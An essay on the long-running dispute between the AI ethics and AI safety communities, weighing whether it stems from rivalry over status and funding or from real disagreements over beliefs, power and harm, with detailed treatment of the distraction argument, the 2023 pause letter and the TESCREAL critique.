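# Is the feud between AI ethics and AI safety about substance or about rivalry for attention and funding?

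## The two camps and how they fell out, 2015 to 2026

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and advocates who want to limit the damage from artificial intelligence. People in AI ethics work mainly on harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software, surveillance, the exploitation of data labellers and the concentration of power in a few companies. People in AI safety work mainly on the risk that very capable AI might escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. Members of the two communities have attacked each other in open letters, papers and interviews since the early 2020s. Some observers attribute the feud to competition for status, attention and funding. Many AI-ethics scholars reply that they object to what the other side believes, whom it serves and what it builds.

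A few terms recur in the dispute. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. *Doomsday to Utopia* (ITPro Today, 2023) recounts how the movement began with causes such as global poverty and later turned towards advanced AI. EA donors were early funders of AI safety. Longtermism, which many effective altruists hold, is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, a web forum where people first developed many of the arguments about AI risk.

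Even the names of the camps are in dispute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the obvious definition of AI safety, any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, clashes with how people in the field use the term. That definition would also cover most of AI ethics. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) raise a related complaint in *Views on AI aren't binary*, that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety matter for the people it affects.

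Bristow and her co-authors also think two camps are too few. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether AI companies' power is antidemocratic, and whether openly released models are dangerous, and neither stereotype predicts all of a person's answers. Some people have moved between the camps. The philosopher Émile Torres, now among the harshest critics of AI safety, told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* about spending ten years in the movements around AI safety.

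### How AI safety grew

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed, a scholar of technology and society, and four colleagues at Princeton published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a detailed outside account of how the AI safety camp formed. They treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and ask how it sustains itself. According to a talk abstract from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, they analysed four sites where the community does this: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that the team began in 2022 by looking at the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the later-disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried.

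Online community-building covers web forums and career advice. Ahmed's example is 80,000 Hours, an EA careers site that ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to Ahmed, the site argued early on that everybody worked on ethics and nobody on existential risk. A newcomer might read a small canon of books, join the forums and find work through the site's job board, perhaps at an AI company. If her summary is fair, the site was using a comparison with AI ethics to recruit people before most of the public had heard of either camp.

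Forecasting turns a speculative worry into a number that outsiders can repeat. For example, according to ITPro Today, machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 by AI Impacts, a research group with EA-affiliated funding, gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that humans' failure to control AI would end humanity, and a prominent technology campaigner then cited the figure. Research papers circulate quickly, often on forums and without peer review, so researchers build on one another's work within days or weeks. Prize competitions pay for good answers to problems the community has chosen, which gives outsiders a reason to work on them.

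Ahmed and her colleagues are not neutral observers. Their paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power, alongside an attack on AI safety's ideology by Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, and the issue's editors told Hendrix that contributors helped review one another's work. But an article from the other side supports much of their description. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* was published by Transformer, whose main funder is also the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety. It describes a field that built its own "parallel universe for knowledge creation", with its own training schemes, donors and forums. It adds that most academics dismissed the subject as fringe until quite recently, a reason for the separation that Ahmed's account leaves in the background. One would expect a closed network with its own money from people seeking influence,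 but also from people whom universities would not take seriously.

### From separate fields to open quarrel

The two fields grew with little contact after 2015. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) reports that Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre at Berkeley for AI compatible with human interests. AI ethics grew out of studies of systems already in use. Researchers showed in 2018 that face-analysis software made more errors on some combinations of race and gender than on others, and in 2019 that a health-care algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care. The field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, date from 2018. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) described AI safety as a nascent research community, and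 at that time it had no conference of its own.

Gebru, then co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The dispute did not involve AI safety and became a grievance in the feud only later. Bristow and colleagues record the complaint that companies penalised people for pointing out present harms and now invest heavily in the safety camp's concerns.

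By the autumn of 2022 the hostility was plain to newcomers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI to work on safety, said in a talk that November that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant almost the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) quotes the remark and calls it overly pointed but truer than one might wish.

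OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks after that talk, and the quarrel gained a large audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and Russell, but the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not. Within days the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that the letter presented a speculative risk and distracted from real ones, and Gebru and her co-authors on the language-model paper published their own reply. Theirs was an early and prominent use of the distraction claim, which holds that talk of existential risk draws attention, money or regulation away from AI's present harms.

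On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. The new signatories probably hardened opinion more than the new wording did. Critics could read the March letter as an attempt to restrain the companies, but anyone who suspected that talk of extinction served corporate interests could now cite the company heads' signatures on the May statement.

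Remarks by leading figures that year made matters worse. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) collects two of them. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked about the risks that Gebru's paper described, said he considered the replacement of humans by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Both men were setting priorities based on how likely they thought such catastrophes were, but their remarks sounded dismissive to people who had spent their careers on discrimination.

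Efforts at reconciliation became more visible in 2025. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name includes both camps' terms, held its first conference that February and its second in 2026. In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* asked the association's members to set up shared research programmes and venues, though it also found the divide "increasingly explicit". In March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* set out four ways to handle the tension: trying to discredit the other side, refusing to engage with it, working politely in parallel, or mapping the disagreements and cooperating where possible. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour cooperation, but only on research problems that both fields share, such as transparency and weak governance. They leave the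 task of reconciling the communities to sociologists.

AI safety also shows signs of movement. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026), the field has answered its critics by taking in work on governance and on the wider systems around a model. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, defines AI safety broadly enough to cover harms throughout an AI system's life cycle. Still, most of this comes from scholars who were already willing to work with the other camp, and it is some way from a truce between the people who fell out in 2023.

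The criticism has also continued. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) argue in *AI going rogue?* that speculation about existential risk hampers the regulation of present harms, a version of the distraction claim that criticizes assumptions rather than personalities. Silva and Oduro, writing in November 2026, are much harsher. They describe AI safety as a field with deep ties to eugenics that has overshadowed AI ethics. As evidence of the overshadowing, they cite a count of 69,290 conference papers, in which safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook that of ethics.

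They also report that none of the 2,182 safety papers makes race a central topic. Much of that result comes from how the papers were sorted. A language model placed each paper in exactly one class, and the definition of ethics included discrimination while the definition of safety did not, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally be classed as ethics. Their finding that only eight safety papers mention race at all is more informative, since the definitions did not prevent a safety paper from mentioning it.

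### Factions in the press

Journalists were describing a conflict between the two camps before most readers had heard of either. In August 2022, Piper (2022) told Vox readers in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* that the groups were "deeply divided". Piper argued that they need not be, since climate scientists who study today's warming do not usually condemn those who study its distant effects. The word "factions" became common after the pause letter, but outlets divided the field differently. Semafor sorted worries about AI into five kinds, while ITPro Today's guide to "rival factions" listed four groups, with "AI doomers" separate from AI safety.

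Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) divides the debate into doomsayers, reformers and national-security "warriors", and presents their dispute as partly a contest over control and resources. The essay openly sides with the reformers. When OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive in November 2023, Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* set doomers against accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, and did not count AI ethics as one of the two sides.

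Two studies of press coverage help only indirectly, because neither measured how often reporters set the two camps against each other. In *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), Vicsek and colleagues report that 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* dwelt more on everyday uses and current impacts than on speculative futures. The articles date from the year before the boom in generative AI, so they show coverage before the quarrel became news. A later summary of research on three newspapers, the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, notes frequent comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons and climate change.

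### Motive and reason

Debates about the cause of the feud tend to confuse why people quarrel with whether they are right. A critic of AI safety may resent the grants that go to that camp and still be correct that its forecasts rest on thin evidence. An AI safety researcher may be paid by an AI company and still have a sound argument about loss of control. Showing that someone has a motive doesn't refute their argument, though it does bear on how far to trust them when a reader can't check the argument.

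One way to separate the explanations is to ask whether the quarrel would end if money and attention were unlimited. If it would, scarcity is driving it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come close to this view when they define the divide as a struggle over scarce resources such as public attention and funding, though they trace that struggle to differing views of the risks. Even if scarcity is the cause, the quarrel is not necessarily selfish, because people who sincerely believe a cause is urgent will also fight for a limited budget. Some goods also cannot be made plentiful. Legislators have limited time, and only one camp can be the leading authority on AI's dangers.

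The second test is whether the quarrel would end if both sides agreed on how likely catastrophe is. If it would, it is at bottom a disagreement about facts. Bristow and colleagues give reason to doubt that it would. They regard the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the root differences, which feeds disputes about urgency, budgets and good faith. But they hold that the camps would differ in values whatever odds they assigned, with AI safety leaning towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and AI ethics giving priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. This is their reading of the literature, and they did not measure it. Rivalry could also keep the quarrel going after the camps agreed on the odds, so this test cannot settle the matter without the first.

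## The argument that the feud is a contest for status and money

The rivalry explanation began in replies to the distraction claim. Writers sympathetic to AI safety noticed that campaigners seldom tell the public to stop worrying about a related problem, and wondered why so many did so with AI. Some concluded that the complaint was really about status. A reader can accept the early steps of this argument without accepting its conclusion.

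### Alexander's comparisons

In July 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the *Washington Post* that people should fear what AI already is and stop worrying about evil superintelligence. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is widely read in the rationalist community, replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that the article listed present harms but gave no reason to think superintelligence would be harmless. He suspected that Acemoglu did not care about the subject and had used the contrast to win a few more readers.

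Some of Alexander's own readers then offered a better version of Acemoglu's case. Public interest in AI is limited, they suggested, so whatever long-term risk uses up is lost to unemployment or autonomous weapons. Alexander answered the next day in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*

He put other causes into the same sentence. Nobody says that we should worry about police faking evidence instead of police brutality, or about people dying of pneumonia today instead of pandemic preparedness. Yet the second pair closely resembles the AI case, since it also sets a smaller, certain danger against a large, speculative one. If every cause drew on one limited pool of concern, such arguments ought to be common.

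Alexander borrows a distinction from economics. Two causes are complements if concern about one increases concern about the other, and substitutes if it reduces it. Police brutality and faked evidence are probably complements, because people who hear about either trust the police less. Most pairs of causes are unrelated, and compete for newspaper columns only in the way that vineyards and space programmes compete for labour and land. The distraction claim requires near-term and long-term AI risk to be substitutes, but Alexander could think of hardly any other pair of causes that people treat that way, except when one political party is trying to derail the other.

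There are more such pairs than he allows. Critics of solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, have long argued that talk of it weakens the pressure to cut emissions. They worry that a speculative topic gives an industry an excuse, and many AI-ethics scholars say something similar about talk of extinction and the AI companies.

Alexander thinks the argument works better for money, since a funder with a fixed budget for disability must choose between research on cures and support for disabled people. But he points out that there was no general AI fund for critics to redirect. Money for long-term AI work came from donors such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grant-maker. If the Fund gave up on AI, it would probably turn to nuclear war or pandemics, and Musk would move on to another project. Neither would pay for research on algorithmic bias.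 This argument is good for the donors of 2021 but weaker for government funding, since governments have no prior commitment to existential risk, and it doesn't apply to legislators' time or young researchers' career choices.

In Alexander's account, the hostility comes from a disagreement about facts and a mistake about where the money would go, not from critics wanting status. He supposed that causes have a kind of informal agreement not to attack each other, which breaks down when one side considers the other's work completely useless, since defunding it would lose nothing of value. Long-term AI risk sounds like science fiction to many commentators, so they see its funding as money available for better uses and are annoyed when funders don't redirect it. His argument therefore supports the rivalry explanation less than his place in its history suggests.

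Acemoglu is also an odd starting point for this argument, because he is an economist with no evident stake in the grants or reputation of AI ethics.

### Byrnes's argument about status

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought Alexander had not been cynical enough. In September 2023 he proposed a different solution to Alexander's puzzle, roughly as follows.

1. Read literally, the distraction claim is about a finite supply of headlines, laws and money.
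2. By the same logic police incompetence would be a distraction from police corruption, and health care reform a distraction from climate change. Almost nobody says so.
3. People who make the claim about AI are therefore probably moved by something else, even if they have never put it into words.
4. To endorse action against extinction risk is to concede that its leading advocates, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, were right all along, and that prominent opponents such as Gebru were wrong. Yudkowsky's side then gains credibility on every other subject, and Gebru's side loses it.
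5. Because Yudkowsky's side appears to care less about bias and misinformation, critics expect those causes to suffer when its standing rises.

Byrnes supports the fourth step with the police example. The people who complain about incompetent police are mostly the same people who complain about corrupt police, so putting them on the evening news helps both causes. His contrasting example is American drug policy, where it sounds quite natural for someone on the left to call the war on drug cartels a distraction from methadone clinics and poverty reduction. He thinks this is because supporters of the two policies oppose each other on almost everything else.

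The second and third steps are too strong. Byrnes admits an exception for cause prioritisation, the EA practice of ranking problems against one another, though he would be shocked if critics of AI safety had reached their view that way. But scholars do make the literal claim. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller describe the "Distraction Argument" as a complaint about finite talent, funding and attention. They also add a moral point missing from Byrnes's reading, that justice for marginalised people gets postponed until somebody has dealt with a speculative future risk.

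A commenter under Byrnes's post also questioned his account of how newspapers work, arguing that many reporters have fixed beats, so a story about extinction may well replace another technology story. Byrnes replied that this holds only in the short run, since editors moved many reporters to Ukraine after Russia invaded. Both could be right, because a critic who complains in the week of an open letter is talking about the short run.

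The drug-policy example has a different problem. Byrnes needs a case in which the two groups dislike each other but don't disagree about policy, and someone who calls the war on cartels a distraction usually also believes that the war fails and does harm. Even his fifth step is partly about substance. If critics fear that people who care little about discrimination will end up advising governments on AI, the critics are competing for standing because of what they would do with it.

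If Byrnes is right that group status drives the objection, it should weaken once people stop associating extinction risk with one group. He therefore asks AI safety advocates never to argue for their cause "instead of" present harms, and to publicise that people across the political spectrum share their worry. He cites a survey of the American public in which the answers of Democrats, Republicans and independents about extinction risk lay within six percentage points of each other. The survey shows that ordinary voters had not yet taken sides by party, but it doesn't show why researchers in AI ethics object.

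### The demon objection

The best reply to Byrnes came from a commenter who is sceptical about existential risk but also dislikes the distraction claim. Byrnes's comparison with corruption and incompetence assumes that both problems are real. The commenter wrote that, to a sceptic, the choice is between police corruption and demonic possession of the police. A reformer who found the newspapers full of possessed officers, and whose interviewer wanted to talk about demons, would mean it literally when calling demons a distraction from corruption.

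Byrnes answered that the reformer's tone would depend on whose side the believers seemed to be on. A climate scientist may find some environmentalists' spiritual beliefs absurd but still speak diplomatically about those environmentalists because they are allies. Likewise, critics of AI companies could welcome the public's new suspicion of AI and steer it towards copyright or labour. Some instead attack the people worried about extinction, which Byrnes takes as a sign that they see those people as opponents.

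The commenter accepted part of this and added a motive that Byrnes had not mentioned, which is that sceptics don't want to look like fools by association if the predictions fail. But there may be a good reason to choose sides. Gebru holds that AI safety does more harm than good, for instance by helping to start OpenAI. If the spiritual environmentalists were blocking wind farms, the scientist would be right to oppose them openly, however much publicity they brought to the climate.

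This seems to me the weakest point of Byrnes's theory. The teams would be hostile to each other if status caused the quarrel, but also if each side had judged the other by its actions. Telling these explanations apart would require critics who share Gebru's view of the harm but have no standing to lose, or critics with standing to lose who don't share her view.

Another commenter said that journalists tend to use "distraction" for anything that draws attention away, while many people in AI ethics mean a diversion that technology companies created on purpose to hide their own misconduct. Police comparisons partly answer the charge of distraction in the journalists' sense, but they hardly answer the accusation against companies, which depends on evidence of what the companies did.

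### Who asks whom to be quiet

The Swedish mathematician Häggström, who says openly that his heart is on the AI safety side, writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that he had expected to find each camp accusing the other of taking all the attention. He found instead that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The exceptions he lists are an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky and comparisons such as Hinton's between extinction and discrimination. The AI safety researchers he talks to are almost never annoyed by AI ethicists' work, only by the demand that talk of extinction should stop.

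He bases this on his own reading and conversations and offers no count. Participants in Effective Altruism (EA) Forum discussions report the same pattern, though some qualify it. One noted that AI ethicists also face harsh criticism from mainstream machine learning researchers, popular writers close to EA and anonymous trolls, and may not distinguish these critics from AI safety researchers. Alexander, one such popular writer, admits in his reply to Acemoglu that he tends to put down research on near-term risks, but stresses that he does not speak for the AI safety movement, whose representatives keep offering alliances.

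Another participant attributed the asymmetry to power, saying that AI safety researchers worked closely with the large AI companies and influenced them far more than AI ethicists could, so their critics could respond only with words. Even if that account is wrong, the camps' views of each other's work could explain the asymmetry whether or not anyone cared about status. If one camp considers the other's work useful but minor, while the other considers the first camp's work harmful, only the second camp will ask the first to stop.

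Häggström goes on to ask why AI ethicists dismiss existential risk. In his experience they rarely give reasons, and the reasons they do give tend to fall apart under examination, so he looks for psychological causes. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay and offers three:

- Speakers who began by joking about science fiction in order to sound sensible may have repeated the joke until they believed it.
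- People who interpret society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone alike.
- AI safety advocates may have given the impression that the matter is not urgent, by appealing to people who will live thousands or millions of years from now.

None of these is about money, and only the joking speakers are protecting their reputations. Under the third, AI safety is partly to blame, and Häggström, who used to make the longtermist argument in public, now recommends making it less often.

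Even if the criticism is weak, that is doubtful evidence of psychological causes. A forum essayist who is sceptical about AI risk has suggested a simpler explanation. People who believe that AI may kill everybody have an overwhelming reason to write careful papers about it, and can find paid jobs doing so, while those who do not believe it usually work on something else. The few disbelievers who do write are mostly angry, amused or afraid of what the movement will do. Readers would therefore meet hostile and careless criticism even if the movement were wrong. A commenter objected that much early work on existential risk earned its writers neither money nor respect. This is a fair correction to the claim about jobs, but it does not affect the rest of the argument.

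### Divided opinion on the forums

Writers on the EA and rationalist forums disagree about whether their critics want status. In one Effective Altruism Forum thread, a commenter said that some critics, mostly academic philosophers, compete with EA for funding and prestige, while others believe that EA is power-hungry and provides cover for large technology companies. The commenter counted Gebru and the research institute she founded among these principled opponents, and judged them more technically skilled and more interested in the truth than the philosophers, though harsher in tone.

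Another participant rejected the division and saw only differences of degree. The evidence for the funding motive was also slight. It was mostly complaints about a British government taskforce on AI, and someone with no financial interest could have made the same complaints. Still, a commenter so ready to suspect a contest for money notably exempted the best-known critic.

In their posts, Alexander and Byrnes address only the distraction claim. Both wrote before April 2024, when Gebru and Torres published their paper on TESCREAL. The acronym stands for seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, that Gebru and Torres treat as one bundle of ideologies with roots in eugenics. Byrnes names Gebru as an opponent but does not discuss her charges against the movement.

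Häggström does respond to the paper. He objects that Gebru and Torres condemn AI safety for its origins, and that they leave out the end of Hinton's comparison, where Hinton said that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". He also concedes that the heads of the leading AI companies endorse safety in public while racing ahead with AI development, which fits Torres's view that AI safety and the push for faster AI belong together.

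Other posts, responding to the TESCREAL idea or to earlier criticism of longtermism, also explain the feud mainly by differences in belief. Christopher King's *How to respond to the recent condemnations of the rationalist community* answers Twitter posts that predate the paper. He thinks the two camps want much the same things but disagree about how likely a runaway superintelligence is, and misunderstand each other's habits of conversation. Bristow and her co-authors give an example of such a misunderstanding in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the first version of their paper. They had heard of AI safety people who went to AI-ethics conferences and asked researchers point-blank why they dismissed the risk, which made the researchers feel interrogated.

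An Effective Altruism Forum post, *how to engage with ai 4 social justice actors*, describes Gebru and her colleagues as natural allies and attributes her hostility partly to Torres's critique of longtermism. The status theory was made to explain one complaint, and writers who faced the larger ideological attack mostly offered other explanations.

### Motives on both sides

Anyone can impute motives, as Schneier on Security does to every faction. Bristow and colleagues list what technology companies gain from talk of extinction: publicity for the power of their products, influence over regulation, recruits and investment. They also record complaints that members of the AI safety camp gloated over their media coverage. Byrnes's argument gives no reason to suspect only one side. If AI ethicists object to extinction talk because it lowers their standing, AI safety researchers may promote it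 to raise their own.

Rivalry still plausibly plays some role. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a work on evaluating generative AI, counts financial interests and competitive drives among the causes of the divide but calls it simplistic to treat them as the only ones. This modest claim is easier to defend than Byrnes's suggestion that status underlies the distraction claim as a whole.

The explanation has also become part of the feud. Byrnes wrote his post partly to persuade his own side to stop escalating it. Within three months, Bristow and her co-authors cited the post in the first version of their paper as an example of the disrespect that AI ethicists resent, because it dismissed their concerns as "merely arguments about status". The complaint is understandable, since naming a critic's motive does not answer the criticism.

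## The argument that the feud is about beliefs, power and harm

### The Stochastic Parrots statement

The organisers of the March 2023 pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper behind Gebru's exit from Google. The title compares language models to parrots because they string together likely words without understanding what they mean. Four of the paper's authors replied within days: Gebru, the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, and Margaret Mitchell, who had also led Google's Ethical AI team.

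They accepted some of what the letter's signatories wanted. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with "a number of recommendations", such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media, which they had proposed in 2021. The Future of Life Institute had also asked for new regulators, audits, and the tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the research institute that Gebru founded, names transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices as the four authors' priorities for regulation. Audits and new regulators would serve both sets of priorities. Tracking computing power matters mainly to people who fear what the largest models may become, and the letter's organisers proposed nothing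 on the treatment of data labellers.

The four authors were worried about harms that were already happening. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces their list: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media that reinforces oppression and pollutes public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The authors described the race to build larger models as a series of choices made for profit, and said people could choose differently.

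They objected mainly to the letter's framing. In the passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they tied the Future of Life Institute to a longtermist vision of enhanced posthumans who colonise space and create trillions of digital people. They called it dangerous to be distracted by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They also argued that such inflated language does harm because it leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text, so they trust the output too readily and hold the machine responsible for what a company did. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

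The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed the letter, gave reasons that partly answer this in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He asked for more transparency and oversight, and for public money for AI in neglected fields such as health research. He stressed that the letter concerned only systems larger than GPT-4. None of this requires a belief in posthumans. Häggström goes further and wants to drop the label "long-term", because many forecasts of the critical breakthrough had shrunk from decades to single-digit years by 2024. Someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years can fear it for the sake of people already alive.

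The argument about accountability is sound, but it doesn't count against AI safety. A company that loses control of its system is still responsible for building it, just as an engineer is responsible for a dam that bursts. The two camps could agree on strict liability for developers and still disagree about whether a system might one day escape its developers' control.

In a post excerpted on OODA Loop, Bender also objected to journalists who asked her about a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. She argued that a schism is a split in something that used to be whole, and these groups never formed a whole. The history supports her, since the fields grew up separately and had little contact. Her point doesn't settle who is right, because people who were never allies can also feud, but it does mean that a "reunion" would be a new alliance. Gebru and Torres place AI safety with the companies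 that are building AGI.

### Seven ideologies and a common ancestor

According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined the term TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for the magazine. Their 2024 paper asks why so many organisations treat AGI as a goal that needs no defence. Their answer combines claims about history, morality and engineering. Readers often accept or reject these claims together, although each could be true without the others.

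The history starts with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, soon to be president of the British Eugenics Society, wrote of a humanity that would "transcend itself" and named the idea transhumanism. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* traces what followed. Transhumanists first organised in 1988, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Gebru and Torres place in that movement, founded an institute for work on superintelligence in 2000 and LessWrong in 2009. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, approached one of their first investors after a conference on the subject in 2010. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) explains that Gebru and Torres treat the seven TESCREAL movements as a "second wave" of eugenics, which aims to redesign people through biotechnology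 instead of controlling who can have children, as the first wave did.

Much of this is documented, but the link is weaker for some of the movements than for others. Effective altruism, for example, started with global poverty. A shared origin also proves little about the movements today. Researchers in AI ethics use correlation, a statistical measure Galton invented, without adopting his politics.

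Gebru and Torres therefore offer evidence that the old attitudes persist. In messages from 1996, leading members of a transhumanist mailing list ranked races by intelligence. A former effective altruist, Carla Cremer, described an internal scoring scheme that deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100. These examples make it hard to dismiss the charge as one about intellectual ancestry alone, but they cannot establish that discriminatory attitudes are "pervasive", the word Jaiswal quotes from the paper. That would require a survey of the people now working on AI safety, or at least examples chosen systematically.

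Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of a "malicious cut" in shortening Hinton's comparison. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) quotes the whole sentence. Without its last fourteen words, Hinton sounds indifferent to discrimination, so the complaint is fair. But the full sentence still contains the ranking that angered his critics, and Hinton had already said on CNN that Gebru's concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines taking over.

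### One bundle or several quarrels

Gebru and Torres also argue that the seven movements share members and a story about the future, in which AGI either abolishes disease and poverty or kills everyone. They call these two versions two sides of the same coin, because both put a godlike machine at the centre of history and give a reason for the right people to build it first. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* includes Torres's view that people who fear AGI and people who want it sooner have nearly identical visions of the future.

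In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan replies that the bundle groups bitter opponents together. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely because he expects AGI to wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI is responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Brennan concedes that the two men share unusual assumptions, such as the belief that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much American Republicans and Democrats have in common. An outsider may find the label useful for that reason, but it does not show that someone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds the others. Gebru and Torres themselves acknowledge that many people working on AGI don't subscribe to the ideologies.

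The comparison with American parties helps both sides. Elections never test an assumption that both parties share, and Gebru and Torres suspect roughly the same about AGI. But people who share assumptions can still want opposite laws, and the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Andreessen matters more to a legislator deciding whether to permit a larger model than what they share.

Häggström observes that people have proposed every possible alliance among AI ethics, AI safety and the accelerationists. At a public debate in June 2023, an accelerationist and an AI ethicist argued together that AI posed no existential risk. Häggström would rather see ethics and safety united against the accelerationists, and he used to find Torres's pairing of safety with acceleration absurd. According to Torres, people in AI safety who ask for a slowdown will rejoin the race once they believe they can control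 the result.

Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres and Yudkowsky therefore want much the same thing from governments in the near term. This makes the feud hard to explain by policy alone, and a defender of the rivalry explanation could cite their agreement as evidence. But pausing while engineers look for a safe way to build superintelligence is different from refusing to build it at all, and Torres has objected to the goal of building superintelligence.

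### Present people and future people

The moral claim is that longtermism justifies sacrifices by people now alive, and it rests on an argument about expected value. According to Globaia, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. An action that lowered the chance of extinction by only one part in 10⁴⁰ would then add 10¹⁸ expected future lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today. By this arithmetic, almost any present harm is worth accepting for a tiny reduction in the risk.

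Brennan answers that philosophers mostly see such results as paradoxes to be solved, and that hardly anybody devotes a career to AI because of a one-in-a-billion chance. People who worry about AI generally expect it to arrive well before 2100. Some of the people Gebru and Torres criticise put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 16 to 20 per cent or more. If that catastrophe killed everyone, even the lower figure would mean about 1.3 billion expected deaths in a population of eight billion, without counting any digital people. The case would then depend entirely on whether 16 per cent is a reasonable estimate, which is a dispute about evidence.

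Brennan at first draws the same conclusion, writing that the "real disagreement" with Torres is "about factual matters". On this account, people worry about AI if they expect it to cause extinction within thirty years, and about climate change if they don't. But by the end of the essay, Brennan says that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The two explanations contradict each other, though neither involves status. The later one fits Torres better, since Torres has called for an end to economic growth and to attempts to control nature, and new evidence about AI timelines wouldn't change those views. The earlier one better fits critics who object only that the forecasts are poor.

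### A machine for every purpose

In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres write that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". This engineering claim doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Engineers test a product against the job it has to do, but AGI has no agreed job, and its proponents define it differently. OpenAI defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while the researchers who popularised the term meant a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings".

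A system built for a defined task can be tested for errors. In a 2018 study, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested software that labels people in photographs as male or female. Because each label is either right or wrong, they could report error rates, which Rolling Stone India gives as up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for white men. No comparable error rates exist for a system that people may use for anything. When Meta offered a model called Galactica for summarising papers, solving mathematics problems "and more", users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, and the company withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

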